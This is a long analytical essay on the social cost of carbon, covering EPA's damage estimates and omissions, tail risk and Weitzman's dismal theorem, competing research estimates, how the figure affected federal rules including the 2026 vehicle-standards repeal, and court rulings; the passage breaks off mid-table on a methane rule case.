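A damage function converts warming into a loss, such as a share of world output. Modelers fit it to what they can observe, mostly how people and crops have fared in unusually hot or cold years, and then extend the curve to temperatures nobody has lived through.

Two hypothetical curves, with T as warming in degrees Celsius, show the difficulty:

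loss in percent = 0.5 × T²

loss in percent = 0.25 × T³

Both damage functions give a loss of 2 percent at 2 °C. At 1 °C, close to the warming the world had reached by 2020, they differ by a quarter of a percentage point, too little to detect in economic records. At 6 °C, the first gives a loss of 18 percent and the second 54 percent.

EPA had to make a choice of this kind when it used Howard and Sterner's pooled study. Howard and Sterner preferred to leave out estimates for warming above 4 °C, because most of the discounted damage in their model came before the world got that hot. EPA kept those estimates because its projections run to 2300 and a significant share of its simulated futures pass 4 °C. Including these few estimates flattens the damage curve, and Howard and Sterner later wrote that this version probably understates the damage. Of the other two damage estimates, DSCIM's losses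 are lower than GIVE's on average but rise faster above 4 °C.

The 2009 version of PAGE, one of the older official models, included an explicit catastrophe. Once warming passes a threshold between 2 and 4 °C, a "discontinuity" such as extreme melting of the Greenland ice sheet becomes possible, and the loss is permanent. EPA's 2023 method has no general term like this. Howard and Sterner had estimated a separate effect for catastrophic damage, but EPA dropped it because it rested on five older studies without much empirical basis. EPA also declined to add the 25 percent that William Nordhaus adds in DICE for missing damage. The official value nearly quadrupled even though its allowance for catastrophe became less explicit.

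### What makes up the $185 estimate

Rennert and colleagues, whose GIVE model supplied one of EPA's three damage estimates, split their social cost of carbon into four parts. They put the total at $185 for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, using a starting discount rate of 2 percent.

| Damage | Average per ton | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heat and cold | $90 | $39 to $165 |
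| Agriculture | $84 | −$23 to $263 |
| Energy for buildings | $9 | $4 to $15 |
| Rising seas | $2 | $0 to $4 |
| Total | $185 | $44 to $413 |

The negative figure for agriculture means that in some runs the extra carbon dioxide and warmth help farmers more than they hurt them. Rising seas contribute only $2, partly because the sea responds slowly to warming, so most of the loss comes late and discounting shrinks it. The model also assumes that people on each stretch of coast foresee the rise perfectly and choose the cheapest defense. EPA cites research showing that real communities invest far less in protection than this kind of model predicts.

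The range of $44 to $413 is narrower than the true uncertainty. Rennert and colleagues varied population, economic growth, emissions, climate response, and the effects on deaths and crops. They did not vary the damage estimates for energy or coasts, because the underlying studies provided no basis for doing so. The range also cannot reflect harms that the model omits.

Estimating damage to the whole economy at once gives broadly similar totals. Rennert and colleagues got an average of $152 when they put DICE's damage function into the same model, although that function is meant to be comprehensive and includes the 25 percent addition. Howard and Sterner's function gave an average about 11 percent above $185.

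### What EPA leaves out, and whether it makes the figure too low

EPA lists many omissions from its estimates, including most effects of changing rainfall and extreme weather, nonfatal illness, species loss, ocean acidification, damage to fisheries and forestry, and the costs of migration and war. The estimates also leave out most interactions, such as farms and power plants competing for water from the same shrinking river.

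Tipping points are a partial exception. These are thresholds beyond which a small push causes a large and often irreversible change, such as the dieback of the Amazon forest. EPA's climate model reflects some of the extra warming from melting Arctic sea ice and a slowing Atlantic current, and its sea-level models include the major ice sheets. Methane frozen under the seabed is missing, and the agency is unsure how well its climate model captures thawing permafrost.

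EPA concludes that its values probably underestimate the damage from a ton of emissions. Two studies it cites suggest how much single omissions might matter. In 2021, Dietz and colleagues added eight tipping points to a model and found that the expected social cost of carbon rose by about 25 percent. The same percentage increase would raise EPA's $190 estimate to roughly $237. In 2022, Kaushal and Navrud updated how the FUND model treats species loss, which raised that model's estimate by about 20 percent.

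More candidates have appeared since. *Is Workplace Temperature a Valuable Job Amenity* values the discomfort of working in greater heat at 0.5 percent of world output in 2099 under intermediate emissions and 1.8 percent under very high emissions. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper revised in November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found that researchers usually assume every season warms by the same amount, although summers in the northern middle latitudes are warming faster than the yearly average. Correcting for this increased the projected harm to economic growth at mid-century by about 16 percent.

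It would be a mistake to assume that filling each gap must raise the total. A 2026 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Frances Moore and colleagues estimated how heat and humidity slow physical work. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, the researchers valued this harm at $41 for a ton emitted in 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $1 to $108. They also updated the estimate for agriculture with newer evidence, which cut it from $95 to $29. The total fell:

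$204 − $66 + $41 = $179

Moore had led the earlier crop study that GIVE relies on, so she was revising her own result downward. The new numbers also bring EPA's two detailed models closer together, because GIVE had counted far more agricultural damage than DSCIM and no labor damage.

EPA is still probably right that the omissions make its estimate too low, since most of the missing effects it lists are losses. But Noah Kaufman argued that an estimate that leaves out some damages can also overstate the ones it includes. The agriculture revision is an example of such an overstatement.

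### Three official treatments of tail risk

Tail risk is the risk of unlikely but very large losses. From 2010 to 2016, and again in 2021, the interagency working group accounted for it with a separate 95th-percentile value. In 2021 that value was $152, about three times the central estimate of $51.

The 95th percentile is easy to explain, but it is a poor measure of catastrophe. It is the value that 5 percent of model runs exceed, and it does not show how far they exceed it. If the losses in those runs were ten times as large, the average would rise but the 95th percentile would stay at $152. The models behind the figure also left out most of the catastrophes it was supposed to represent.

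In 2023 EPA dropped the separate value and built risk aversion into the average. It did this through η, the parameter in the Ramsey formula that makes an extra dollar worth more to poorer people than to richer ones. With EPA's central value of 1.24, a dollar lost in a future where people consume half as much as today counts about 2.4 times as much as a dollar lost now, before adjusting for pure time preference.

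EPA separates the effect of risk into two parts. The first is uncertainty about future income, which raises the value of cutting emissions because losses hurt most in futures where people are poor. The second depends on which futures have the most damage. Cutting emissions works like insurance and is worth more if damage is largest in poor futures, but it is worth less than the average damage suggests if damage is largest in rich futures, where there is more to lose.

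The agency concedes that 1.24 is probably too low for this purpose. Studies of how people respond to risk suggest values between 2 and 10. At 4, the dollar lost in the half-as-rich future would count 16 times as much. But EPA could not simply raise η, because the parameter also sets how heavily the formula discounts harm to people who are richer than we are. Some economists use formulas that set risk aversion and this discounting separately, but EPA judged those too new and too demanding to adopt.

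Catastrophe can also enter through the discount rate, where it has the opposite effect. A risk of extinction from another cause lowers the value of preventing climate damage, because there may be nobody left to suffer it. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. That rate implies a 91 percent chance of humanity surviving another century.

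The US government has had no official treatment of tail risk since May 2025, because the White House memorandum discourages any dollar value due to uncertainty. But greater uncertainty usually raises the expected damage when the possible errors are mostly underestimates of the losses.

### Weitzman's argument that the tail can outweigh everything else

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change could be unbounded. He called this result the dismal theorem.

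Analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and they cannot rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. Meanwhile, the value of an extra dollar rises steeply as people become poorer. The result depends on whether the probability falls faster than the value of a dollar rises.

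If η is 2, a person with a tenth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as someone does today. The table multiplies that value by an invented probability for each disaster.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance with a fat tail | Value × chance | Chance with a thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
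| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

Each row adds a tenth as much as the one before with the thin tail, so the sum settles at about 1.1, but ten times as much with the fat tail, so the sum grows without limit. In that case, society should give up almost everything it has to carry one certain dollar into the future. The fat-tailed sum also grows without limit if η is EPA's 1.24 instead of 2, because each step down multiplies the value of a dollar by about 17 and divides the probability by only 10.

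The two sets of probabilities match for the mildest disaster and differ only for events that have never been recorded, so an analyst could not use existing data to determine which set is right.

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost any price to remove a minuscule chance of ruin from any source, which no society does. When he tried extreme assumptions in DICE, he got a catastrophe only by combining a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a failure by governments to change course as the evidence came in.

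Robert Pindyck made a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He thought it plausible that the tails are fat, but he saw no sense in treating an extra dollar as infinitely valuable. If the analyst caps the value of an extra dollar, its expected value is finite. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the cap and the damage function. In his view, the case for strong climate policy depends on a catastrophe being reasonably likely, whatever the shape of the tail.

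These replies refute the claim that the loss is infinite, but they do less to make the calculation reliable. If the value of an extra dollar in the table is capped at 10,000, the fat-tailed sum is about 12, and raising the cap to one million raises the sum to about 122. Weitzman had included such a limit in his own paper and compared it to the value of a statistical life, applied to civilization as a whole. He argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and that no market or survey provides it.

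Besides climate change, Weitzman mentioned pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems as possible disasters with fat tails. A society can't spend nearly all its income on each of them.

### How far research estimates now spread

The largest recent estimates come from a different reading of the historical record, not from tail risk. Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, revised in January 2026 and published that year in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton.

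Most earlier studies tested whether a country's economy did worse in years when that country was unusually hot. Comparing countries this way removes anything that affects all of them at once. Bilal and Känzig looked instead at years when the whole planet, oceans included, was warmer than its trend. They used data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and on 43 countries going back to 1860. Across the 173 countries, a 1 °C jump in global temperature lowered world output per person by up to 14 percent, with the low point after six years. They calculate that a permanent rise of 1 °C would lower it by more than 20 percent. Using each country's own temperature, they got about 3 percent.

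They attribute the gap to extreme weather. Droughts, high winds and heavy rain depend more on the temperature of distant oceans than on local temperature. Four kinds of extreme event account for about half of the effect they found. If that is right, their estimate includes much of the damage that EPA's list leaves out, without measuring each harm separately.

| Estimate | Dollars per ton | 95 percent confidence interval |
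|---|---|---|
| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | Above $1,200 | $399 to $2,015 |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | $149 | Includes zero |

Bilal and Känzig set pure time preference at 2 percent a year, so their larger value does not depend on an unusually low discount rate. It depends on treating a warm spell of a few years as a guide to lasting warming. Many of these spells come from natural cycles such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. A tenth of a degree from El Niño may disrupt weather differently from a tenth of a degree of steady warming, and people have more time to adapt to steady warming. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that they are extrapolating, and they report similar results after excluding El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

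Their results also imply that world output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed the loss because it built up in small steps, which is possible, though a loss that large seems hard to overlook.

The headline estimate has also changed between drafts. The May 2024 version of Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* gave $1,065, and another version gave $1,367. Both reported a loss of 12 percent per degree, so the difference of about $300 came from later steps in the calculation.

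Marshall Burke and colleagues also reached very large totals, using a different method, in *Nature* in March 2026. They estimated the damage from past emissions, including the effect of a hot year on economic output long afterward. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages* reports that US emissions since 1990 have already cost the world more than $10 trillion. Counting the delayed effects nearly quintupled the estimated damage attributed to Saudi Aramco, compared with the 2023 draft.

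Burke and colleagues also calculate, according to Nature Asia, that taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will cause about $25,000 of damage by 2100. If each flight emits one to three tons of carbon dioxide per passenger, that is very roughly $800 to $2,500 a ton. Nearly $3 trillion of the damage from US emissions fell on the United States. As a share of the total, this is several times the 6 or 7 percent in EPA's models, which suggests that the domestic figure is as sensitive to the method as the global one.

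A third prominent study, published in *Nature* in April 2024 by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), projected economic losses from climate change. Central banks went on to use its projections, but the researchers retracted it in December 2025, as PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes two problems that critics found. The global results were surprisingly sensitive to faulty data from one small economy, Uzbekistan. The researchers had also treated regions of the same country as more independent than they are, which made the results look too certain. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported that the corrected analysis showed a smaller loss. In a statement from PIK (2025), the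 researchers maintained that the damage is still substantial and exceeds the cost of ambitious climate policy.

Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that such fragility has causes beyond careless data work. The effect of climate on an economy varies by place and changes as people grow richer. There are too few years and countries to estimate all of that variation, so a statistical model has to assume some of it away, and a handful of economic disasters or miracles can then drive the result. Curtin and Burgess reran several prominent studies and found that reasonable changes in method substantially altered the conclusions. They do not deny that emissions do harm, but they recommend caution in applying such estimates to decisions.

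### Evidence, choice and the use of an average

New measurements of harms have changed the estimates moderately. The heat and crop revisions changed the total by $25, or about 12 percent, and replacing DICE's damage function with GIVE's had earlier raised it by about a third. Choices of method have had much larger effects. Bilal and Känzig's estimate became eight times as large when they used global instead of local temperature in the same economic model.

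That switch differs from the choice of a discount rate, because there is a true answer to how much lasting warming reduces output. But finding it would take evidence from several more decades of warming. Until then, a government that adopts $149 or $1,200 is choosing between assumptions that can't be distinguished using the historical record. The case for the larger number is strong enough to suggest that $190 may be too low, but not strong enough to replace it.

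An average becomes less reliable as more of it comes from a few extreme runs. A simple check is to estimate its likely sampling error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With EPA's inputs, Heritage's analysts found a standard deviation of $155 in GIVE, so the average of 10,000 runs has a likely error of about $1.55. With the Lewis distribution for climate sensitivity, the standard deviation was $4,782, which gives a likely error of about $48 on an average of $195. Running the model again with new random draws could plausibly give an average of $150 or $240. This check fails if the tail is fat enough, because the standard deviation then has no stable value.

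EPA's average passes the test, but partly because its models contain so few catastrophes. An official who wanted to include one would have to add it by hand:

catastrophe value per ton = (added probability × loss) ÷ tons emitted

Suppose another trillion tons of carbon dioxide raised the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion in present value, several years of world output. That would add $10 a ton to the social cost of carbon. A ten-point increase would add $100, and if the loss were also ten times as large, it would add $1,000. Pindyck's survey of experts similarly asked about the probability of very large losses and the emission cuts needed to avoid them. This method makes the guesses behind an estimate explicit but doesn't make them more accurate.

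Many decisions don't depend on the guesses about catastrophe. A rule that breaks even at $30 a ton passes a cost-benefit test at the average estimate with no allowance for catastrophe, and adding one would only strengthen the case. A rule that breaks even at $400 fails at EPA's central value but passes at Bilal and Känzig's. An official who relies on the average for that rule is valuing the missing catastrophes at zero, and would do better to state what probability of disaster would change the decision.

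## Whether changing the figure changed the rules

Suppose a rule cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 10 million tons in 2020 at a cost of $60 a ton, or $600 million in total, and brings no other benefit. Whether it passes a cost-benefit test then depends only on the official carbon value.

| Value per ton | Climate benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | $1.9 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| $51 | $510 million | −$90 million |
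| $7 | $70 million | −$530 million |
| None | Not counted | A cost of $600 million with nothing to offset it |

Savings on fuel and electricity, or the benefits of cleaner air, often cover a real rule's cost even when the benefits of cutting carbon aren't counted. If real rules were like the rule in this example, each change in the figure could have started or stopped climate regulation.

### The first five years

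Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, counted how often the figure made a difference. They searched for every major federal rule between May 2008 and April 2013 whose analysis used the social cost of carbon. They found 36 rules with enough information, issued by EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation. These rules contained 53 separate policies, more than half of them efficiency standards for products such as electric motors and dishwashers. For each policy, Hahn and Ritz used the agency's own numbers to calculate net benefits with and without the value of carbon.

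At a 3 percent discount rate, including carbon didn't change whether any of the 53 policies had positive net benefits. Fifty had positive net benefits with or without it. The other three, which limited hazardous pollution from boilers and power plants, had negative net benefits either way, and EPA seems to have adopted them because the law required it to. Carbon made up about 14 percent of net benefits on average. Even the three rules aimed directly at climate change, all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, had positive net benefits because of drivers' fuel savings. At a 7 percent rate for everything except carbon, including carbon changed the result for only one rule, a standard for a type of drink vending machine, whose net benefits went from −$3 million to $9 million.

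The figure had more influence on how strict a rule should be. For 43 policies, the agency had published costs and benefits for at least one option it rejected. Including the social cost of carbon changed which option had the highest net benefits for 12 of them, and agencies chose the new highest-ranked option in six of those 12 cases.

Hahn and Ritz then estimated how many choices the figure might have caused. Agencies picked the top-ranked option 58 percent of the time and any other given option about 11 percent of the time, so coming first seemed to raise an option's chances by 47 percentage points:

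share of decisions changed = 0.47 × (12 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.13

That is about one decision in eight. Hahn and Ritz call the estimate crude, and it may well be too high, because it assumes that agencies chose options for ranking first. An agency that already had a favorite could have made assumptions that put it first. Most of the 43 cases come from the Energy Department, because the other two agencies seldom published enough about the options they rejected.

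In an earlier version of the study, Hahn and Ritz (2014) read agencies' explanations for choosing one option over another and reported that none mentioned carbon dioxide or the social cost of carbon. They also quote Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House regulatory office under President Obama and took part in the interagency working group. He wrote that the values had "played a role in many rulemakings". Both accounts can be right, since agencies often used the values but rarely chose a different option because of them.

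The result depends heavily on fuel savings. Some economists doubt that agencies should count them in full, because drivers who turn down a more efficient car may be avoiding drawbacks that the analysis leaves out. When Hahn and Ritz set fuel savings to zero, carbon became decisive for one of seven vehicle policies. When they also assumed that greenhouse gas standards would stay in force until 2050, carbon became decisive for all three sets of standards.

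### Cost per ton in transport

A later study seems to point the other way. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (Loris, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the yearly cost of 26 climate rules per ton of emissions cut. In transport, 9 of 11 rules cost more per ton than the social cost of carbon. For most of those nine, fuel savings and other benefits made up the difference. Climate accounted for only about a third of the benefits of transport rules, and savings to vehicle owners for 59 percent.

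Nick Loris works at C3 Solutions, which promotes free-market climate policy to conservatives, and Philip Rossetti at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Their two co-authors are at Harvard, and the four declare no funding. Loris made the political argument in an op-ed, *Federal Climate Regulations Have Been a Bad Deal for Society*, first published in The National Interest, after EPA proposed to repeal the basis for its climate rules. He wrote that the nine rules cost more than the carbon value in use when agencies issued them. The study instead compared all 11 rules with a single value, the August 2016 figure, which is $63.70 in 2024 dollars. Seven of the 11 still cost more per ton than the $190 figure, also adjusted for inflation.

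The method also counts a rule's whole cost as the cost of cutting carbon, even when the rule's other benefits exceed that cost. According to the study, the 2010 car standards cost $15.6 billion a year and saved owners $28.2 billion. Loris and colleagues object that the average gasoline price from 2012 to 2024 was 31 percent below the regulators' forecast. But reducing the savings by 31 percent leaves $19.5 billion, which is still more than the cost.

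Some of the costs per ton also look wrong. Dividing a rule's climate benefits by its tons should give roughly the official carbon value of the time. The result is about $830 a ton for the 2010 car standards and about $950 for the 2011 truck standards, but the official value for a 2020 ton was about $39 in 2024 dollars. The tons and the dollars probably cover different periods, which would make these two rules look far more expensive per ton than they were. The yearly dollar totals are more useful, because they show which rules needed a carbon value to pass.

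Loris and colleagues also ask whether, when a rule's benefits are mostly cleaner air or cheaper driving, there is a better way to get them. For example, a direct limit on soot might clean the air at lower cost. That is a good reason to compare more options, but it doesn't show that the rule wasn't worth its cost.

### Six rules with and without climate benefits

The table uses yearly totals, in billions of 2024 dollars, that Loris and colleagues took from government analyses. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

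| Rule | Cost | Climate benefits | Other benefits | Net benefit | Net without climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 47.5 | +63.8 | +35.8 |
| Its replacement, 2019 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Oil and gas, 2024 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 1.8 | +9.3 | −1.2 |
| Cars and light trucks, 2024 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 78.0 | +100.5 | +23.1 |
| Heavy trucks, 2024 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 4.4 | +13.8 | +3.0 |
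| Power plants, 2024 | 4.1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | +20.9 | +3.6 |

The Clean Power Plan would have reduced soot as well as carbon dioxide, and the health benefits alone were about four times the cost. Counting only climate damage in the United States would have cut the climate benefits to roughly $4 billion, but the plan would still have easily passed a cost-benefit test. Loris and colleagues give lower benefits elsewhere in their study, $8.9 billion for climate and $20.3 billion for health, but the health benefits still exceed the cost.

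In his op-ed, Loris argues that EPA had understated the cost, which he puts at $43 billion a year using Energy Information Administration modeling of lost economic output. At that cost, the plan is worth adopting under the higher benefit estimates but not under the lower ones, so the dispute over its cost and health effects matters more than the choice between a global and a domestic carbon value.

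EPA's 2019 replacement required much less of power plants. Using the domestic carbon value, EPA estimated its climate benefits at only about $70 million a year, but its health benefits were about six times its cost. Both administrations' rules therefore passed a cost-benefit test at either administration's carbon value, so the test cannot explain why one replaced the other. On these numbers, an agency seeking the largest net benefit would have kept the Clean Power Plan.

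Rules on methane, the main component of natural gas, depend more on a climate value because they bring fewer other benefits. In 2018 the Interior Department rescinded most of a 2016 rule against wasting methane on public land, using an analysis that counted only domestic climate damage. EPA's 2024 oil and gas rule, the first to use the $190 series in its main analysis, is the only one of the six that fails a cost-benefit test without climate benefits. It would also have passed with the interim value for methane, which was close to the new one. If Americans suffer about a seventh of the damage from methane, as in GAO's comparison for carbon dioxide, the rule would just about break even when only domestic damage is counted. Having no climate value would therefore matter more for this rule than the change from $51 to $190.

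Without climate benefits, the 2024 car standards pass a cost-benefit test only because they save owners $62.9 billion a year. If those savings are also left out, the health and other benefits are about $15 billion, against a cost of $54.9 billion. Climate benefits of $77.3 billion cover the gap, but at the older $51 series they would be only about $21 billion and the rule would fail. The increase to $190 could therefore have decided the outcome, but only for someone who gives the savings to owners little or no weight.

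### Repeals without a carbon value

A month after the May 2025 memorandum, EPA proposed to repeal the 2024 power plant limits without counting climate damage. Its analysis focused on the gains from removing the limits, according to Chemnick. On the 2024 numbers, repeal would save $4.1 billion a year in costs but lose $7.8 billion in health benefits, so leaving out climate damage would not by itself make repeal look worthwhile. Justifying repeal would require different estimates of cost or health, or a reason other than economics.

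On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for all road vehicles, together with the endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. President Trump said the repeal would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes about $1.1 trillion of the savings to cheaper vehicles and $200 billion to electric car chargers that people won't need to buy, but it doesn't estimate what drivers would lose.

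Those losses are in the regulatory impact analysis, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). Less efficient vehicles need more fuel, and gasoline cars need more maintenance than electric ones. EPA calculated the totals shown here, in billions of 2024 dollars, for 2027 to 2055 under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Savings, at 3% | Costs, at 3% | Net at 3% | Net at 7% |
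|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fuel prices, all fuel costs | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | +89 |
| Low oil price, all fuel costs | 1,340 | 1,090 | +250 | +320 |
| Standard fuel prices, first 2.5 years of fuel | 1,290 | 500 | +790 | +600 |
| Low oil price, first 2.5 years of fuel | 1,340 | 420 | +920 | +680 |

In the top row, the costs exceed the entire $1.3 trillion. Former EPA officials told Bloomberg News that this scenario is the closest to how the agency has usually modeled such rules, according to the Daily Herald. At a 7 percent discount rate, the same scenario shows a gain, because buyers save money when they get the car and pay for the extra fuel over many years.

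The low-price scenario assumes that oil costs $47 a barrel instead of $91. EPA included it partly because the standard forecasts leave out President Trump's policies to bring down fuel prices. In the bottom two rows, EPA counts fuel costs only for the first two and a half years of a vehicle's life. It reasons that buyers already take fuel costs into account, so the later fuel savings from an efficient car make up for something else they gave up, such as performance. EPA says that counting fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life probably overstates the cost of repeal, and that counting 2.5 years probably understates it. The net effect of repeal is then likely to be between a loss of $180 billion and a gain of $790 billion at standard fuel prices, before climate damage.

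None of the four scenarios includes climate damage. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) point out in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the health effects of dirtier air are missing too. In *Weakening Climate Protections Will Increase Pollution*, the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that opposes the repeal, estimates the extra emissions at 7.5 to 18 billion tons by 2055. Multiplying those tons by each official value gives a rough idea of how much the missing figure matters.

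| Value per ton | Damage from 7.5 billion tons | Damage from 18 billion tons | Scenarios in which repeal loses money, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 of 4 |
| $7 | $53 billion | $126 billion | 1 of 4 |
| $51 | $383 billion | $918 billion | 2 or 3 of 4 |
| $190 | $1.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 4 of 4 |

This calculation ignores inflation and the timing of the emissions, and the tons may not match EPA's scenarios, but the gaps between the rows are wide enough that the general result should hold. The repeal looks the same with the first Trump administration's domestic value as with no value at all, but it loses money in every scenario with the $190 value. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reports modeling that puts the loss from repealing the car standards alone at $700 billion or more through 2050, counting climate damage and air pollution.

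For climate damage, EPA instead argued that the standards achieve almost nothing. In the final rule, EPA (2026) calculated that exhaust from all American road vehicles would account for about 7 percent of the growth in atmospheric carbon dioxide between 2027 and 2100. It called the resulting effect on temperature and sea level too small to matter. But the social cost of carbon is meant to add up effects that are tiny for each person and fall on billions of people.

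### Whether the figure or the policy came first

The record fits two accounts of how the figure relates to the rules. In one, officials calculate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, and the result shapes the rules. In the other, a president decides how much climate regulation he wants, and officials then adopt a figure that suits the decision.

For the 2026 repeal, the second account is more convincing. EPA went ahead although its most conventional scenario showed a loss, and it wrote in a footnote that it was "not relying on the Regulatory Impact Analysis" for any of the grounds for repeal. That footnote is weaker evidence than it looks, because EPA's main argument was that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to address climate change. If that is correct, no carbon value could have justified keeping the standards. An agency expecting lawsuits also has good reason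 to keep a disputed cost estimate out of its legal case.

Guillén and Chemnick report that in the last days of its review, the White House regulatory office added a 30-page appendix to the draft, nearly half of the 63-page analysis. The appendix argued that buyers prefer gasoline cars so strongly that many would keep old ones to avoid buying electric. EPA had already written a proposal to repeal the standards, so this part of the economic case came after the policy. EPA left the appendix out of the final version. In E&E News's *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, said the draft was an attempt to make the Biden-era rule look like a net loss.

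The six-rule table gives little support for a similar suspicion about the Biden administration, that it raised the figure to get its rules through. Three of the four 2024 rules pass with no carbon value, and the fourth would have passed with the old value for methane, so EPA did not need the higher figure to show that benefits exceeded costs. The higher figure did make the net benefits look larger, and it gave the car standards some protection against critics of fuel savings.

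All of this concerns whether a rule passes, but the figure may matter more for how strict the rule is. The best test would be a change in the figure under the same president. This happened in May 2013, a month after Hahn and Ritz's sample ends, when the central value rose by nearly two thirds under President Obama. The Energy Department publishes costs and benefits for several possible levels of each efficiency standard. If it chose stricter levels after the increase than it had for similar products before, and the higher carbon value explained why those levels ranked higher, that would be good evidence that the figure shapes rules. If the rankings changed but the department's choices didn't, the figure had little effect on how strict the rules were.

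Internal drafts would help too, if they showed whether officials settled on a standard before or after they had the carbon value. Published rules leave out proposals that an agency never considered, or dropped early because they looked too expensive when carbon was valued at $7 a ton. Hahn and Ritz doubt that there were many in the period they studied, because laws and court orders usually determine which rules an agency takes up.

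Another test would use the cost of the last ton each rule cuts. An agency guided by the official figure would tighten a standard until cutting one more ton cost about as much as that figure, after subtracting fuel savings and other benefits. The last ton would then cost roughly the same to cut in cars, power plants and oil wells, and that cost would rise and fall with the official figure. The costs per ton in Loris and colleagues' study can't be used for this test, because they are averages for whole rules and leave out the other benefits.

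## Whether courts, states or statutes can hold a figure steady

A president can withdraw the social cost of carbon in a day because no federal statute sets it. President Trump withdrew it in 2017, the Biden administration restored it within six weeks of taking office, and Trump withdrew it again in 2025. To repeal a rule, by contrast, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comment, answer objections and defend the result in court.

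Even under one president, the figure binds agencies only loosely. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017), a running record of federal decisions, gives examples from administrations of both parties. In January 2020, almost three years after President Trump's first order, the Department of Energy issued efficiency standards that largely followed the disbanded working group, including its use of global damage and its full range of discount rates. In December 2023, President Biden's working group told agencies to use its own interim values, estimates that followed the new Circular A-4, or EPA's estimates, whichever they thought best suited the decision. The government-wide figure had therefore stopped being uniform 13 months before President Trump withdrew it.

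### What courts have allowed

In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals approved the working group's figure. Makers of commercial refrigerators had challenged efficiency standards that the Department of Energy issued in 2014, arguing that the law on energy efficiency did not let the department count climate damage. The court disagreed because the law tells the department to consider the national need to conserve energy, which the judges read as including the environmental harm that conservation avoids.

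The manufacturers also objected that the department had compared 30 years of costs with centuries of benefits. The court accepted the department's answer that it had compared the cost of each year's emission cuts with the lifetime value of those same cuts. The court also found it reasonable to compare global benefits with national costs, because carbon released in the United States affects the climate everywhere and the manufacturers did not identify any global costs that the department had missed.

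The court was lenient about the models. The US Chamber of Commerce had objected that the working group kept its members' names private, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. The department never answered these points one by one, but the judges were satisfied because it acknowledged the estimates' limitations and cited documents supporting them. Since they were deferring to an agency that had given reasons, an agency with good reasons for a different figure could hope for the same treatment. Jeffrey Bossert Clark, one of the lawyers on the losing side, signed the May 2025 memorandum nine years later.

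### What happened when an agency switched to a smaller figure

*State of California et al v. Zinke et al* (2020), usually cited as *California v. Bernhardt*, tested the domestic figure. In 2016 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management limited the methane that oil and gas companies could waste on public land, and in 2018 it rescinded most of those limits. The court's order gives the bureau's ten-year estimates for both decisions.

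| Over ten years | 2016 rule | 2018 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | $1.2 to $1.5 billion paid | $1.36 to $1.63 billion saved |
| Natural gas captured | $603 to $764 million gained | $559 to $734 million lost |
| Methane damage | $1.6 to $1.9 billion avoided | $66 to $259 million added |

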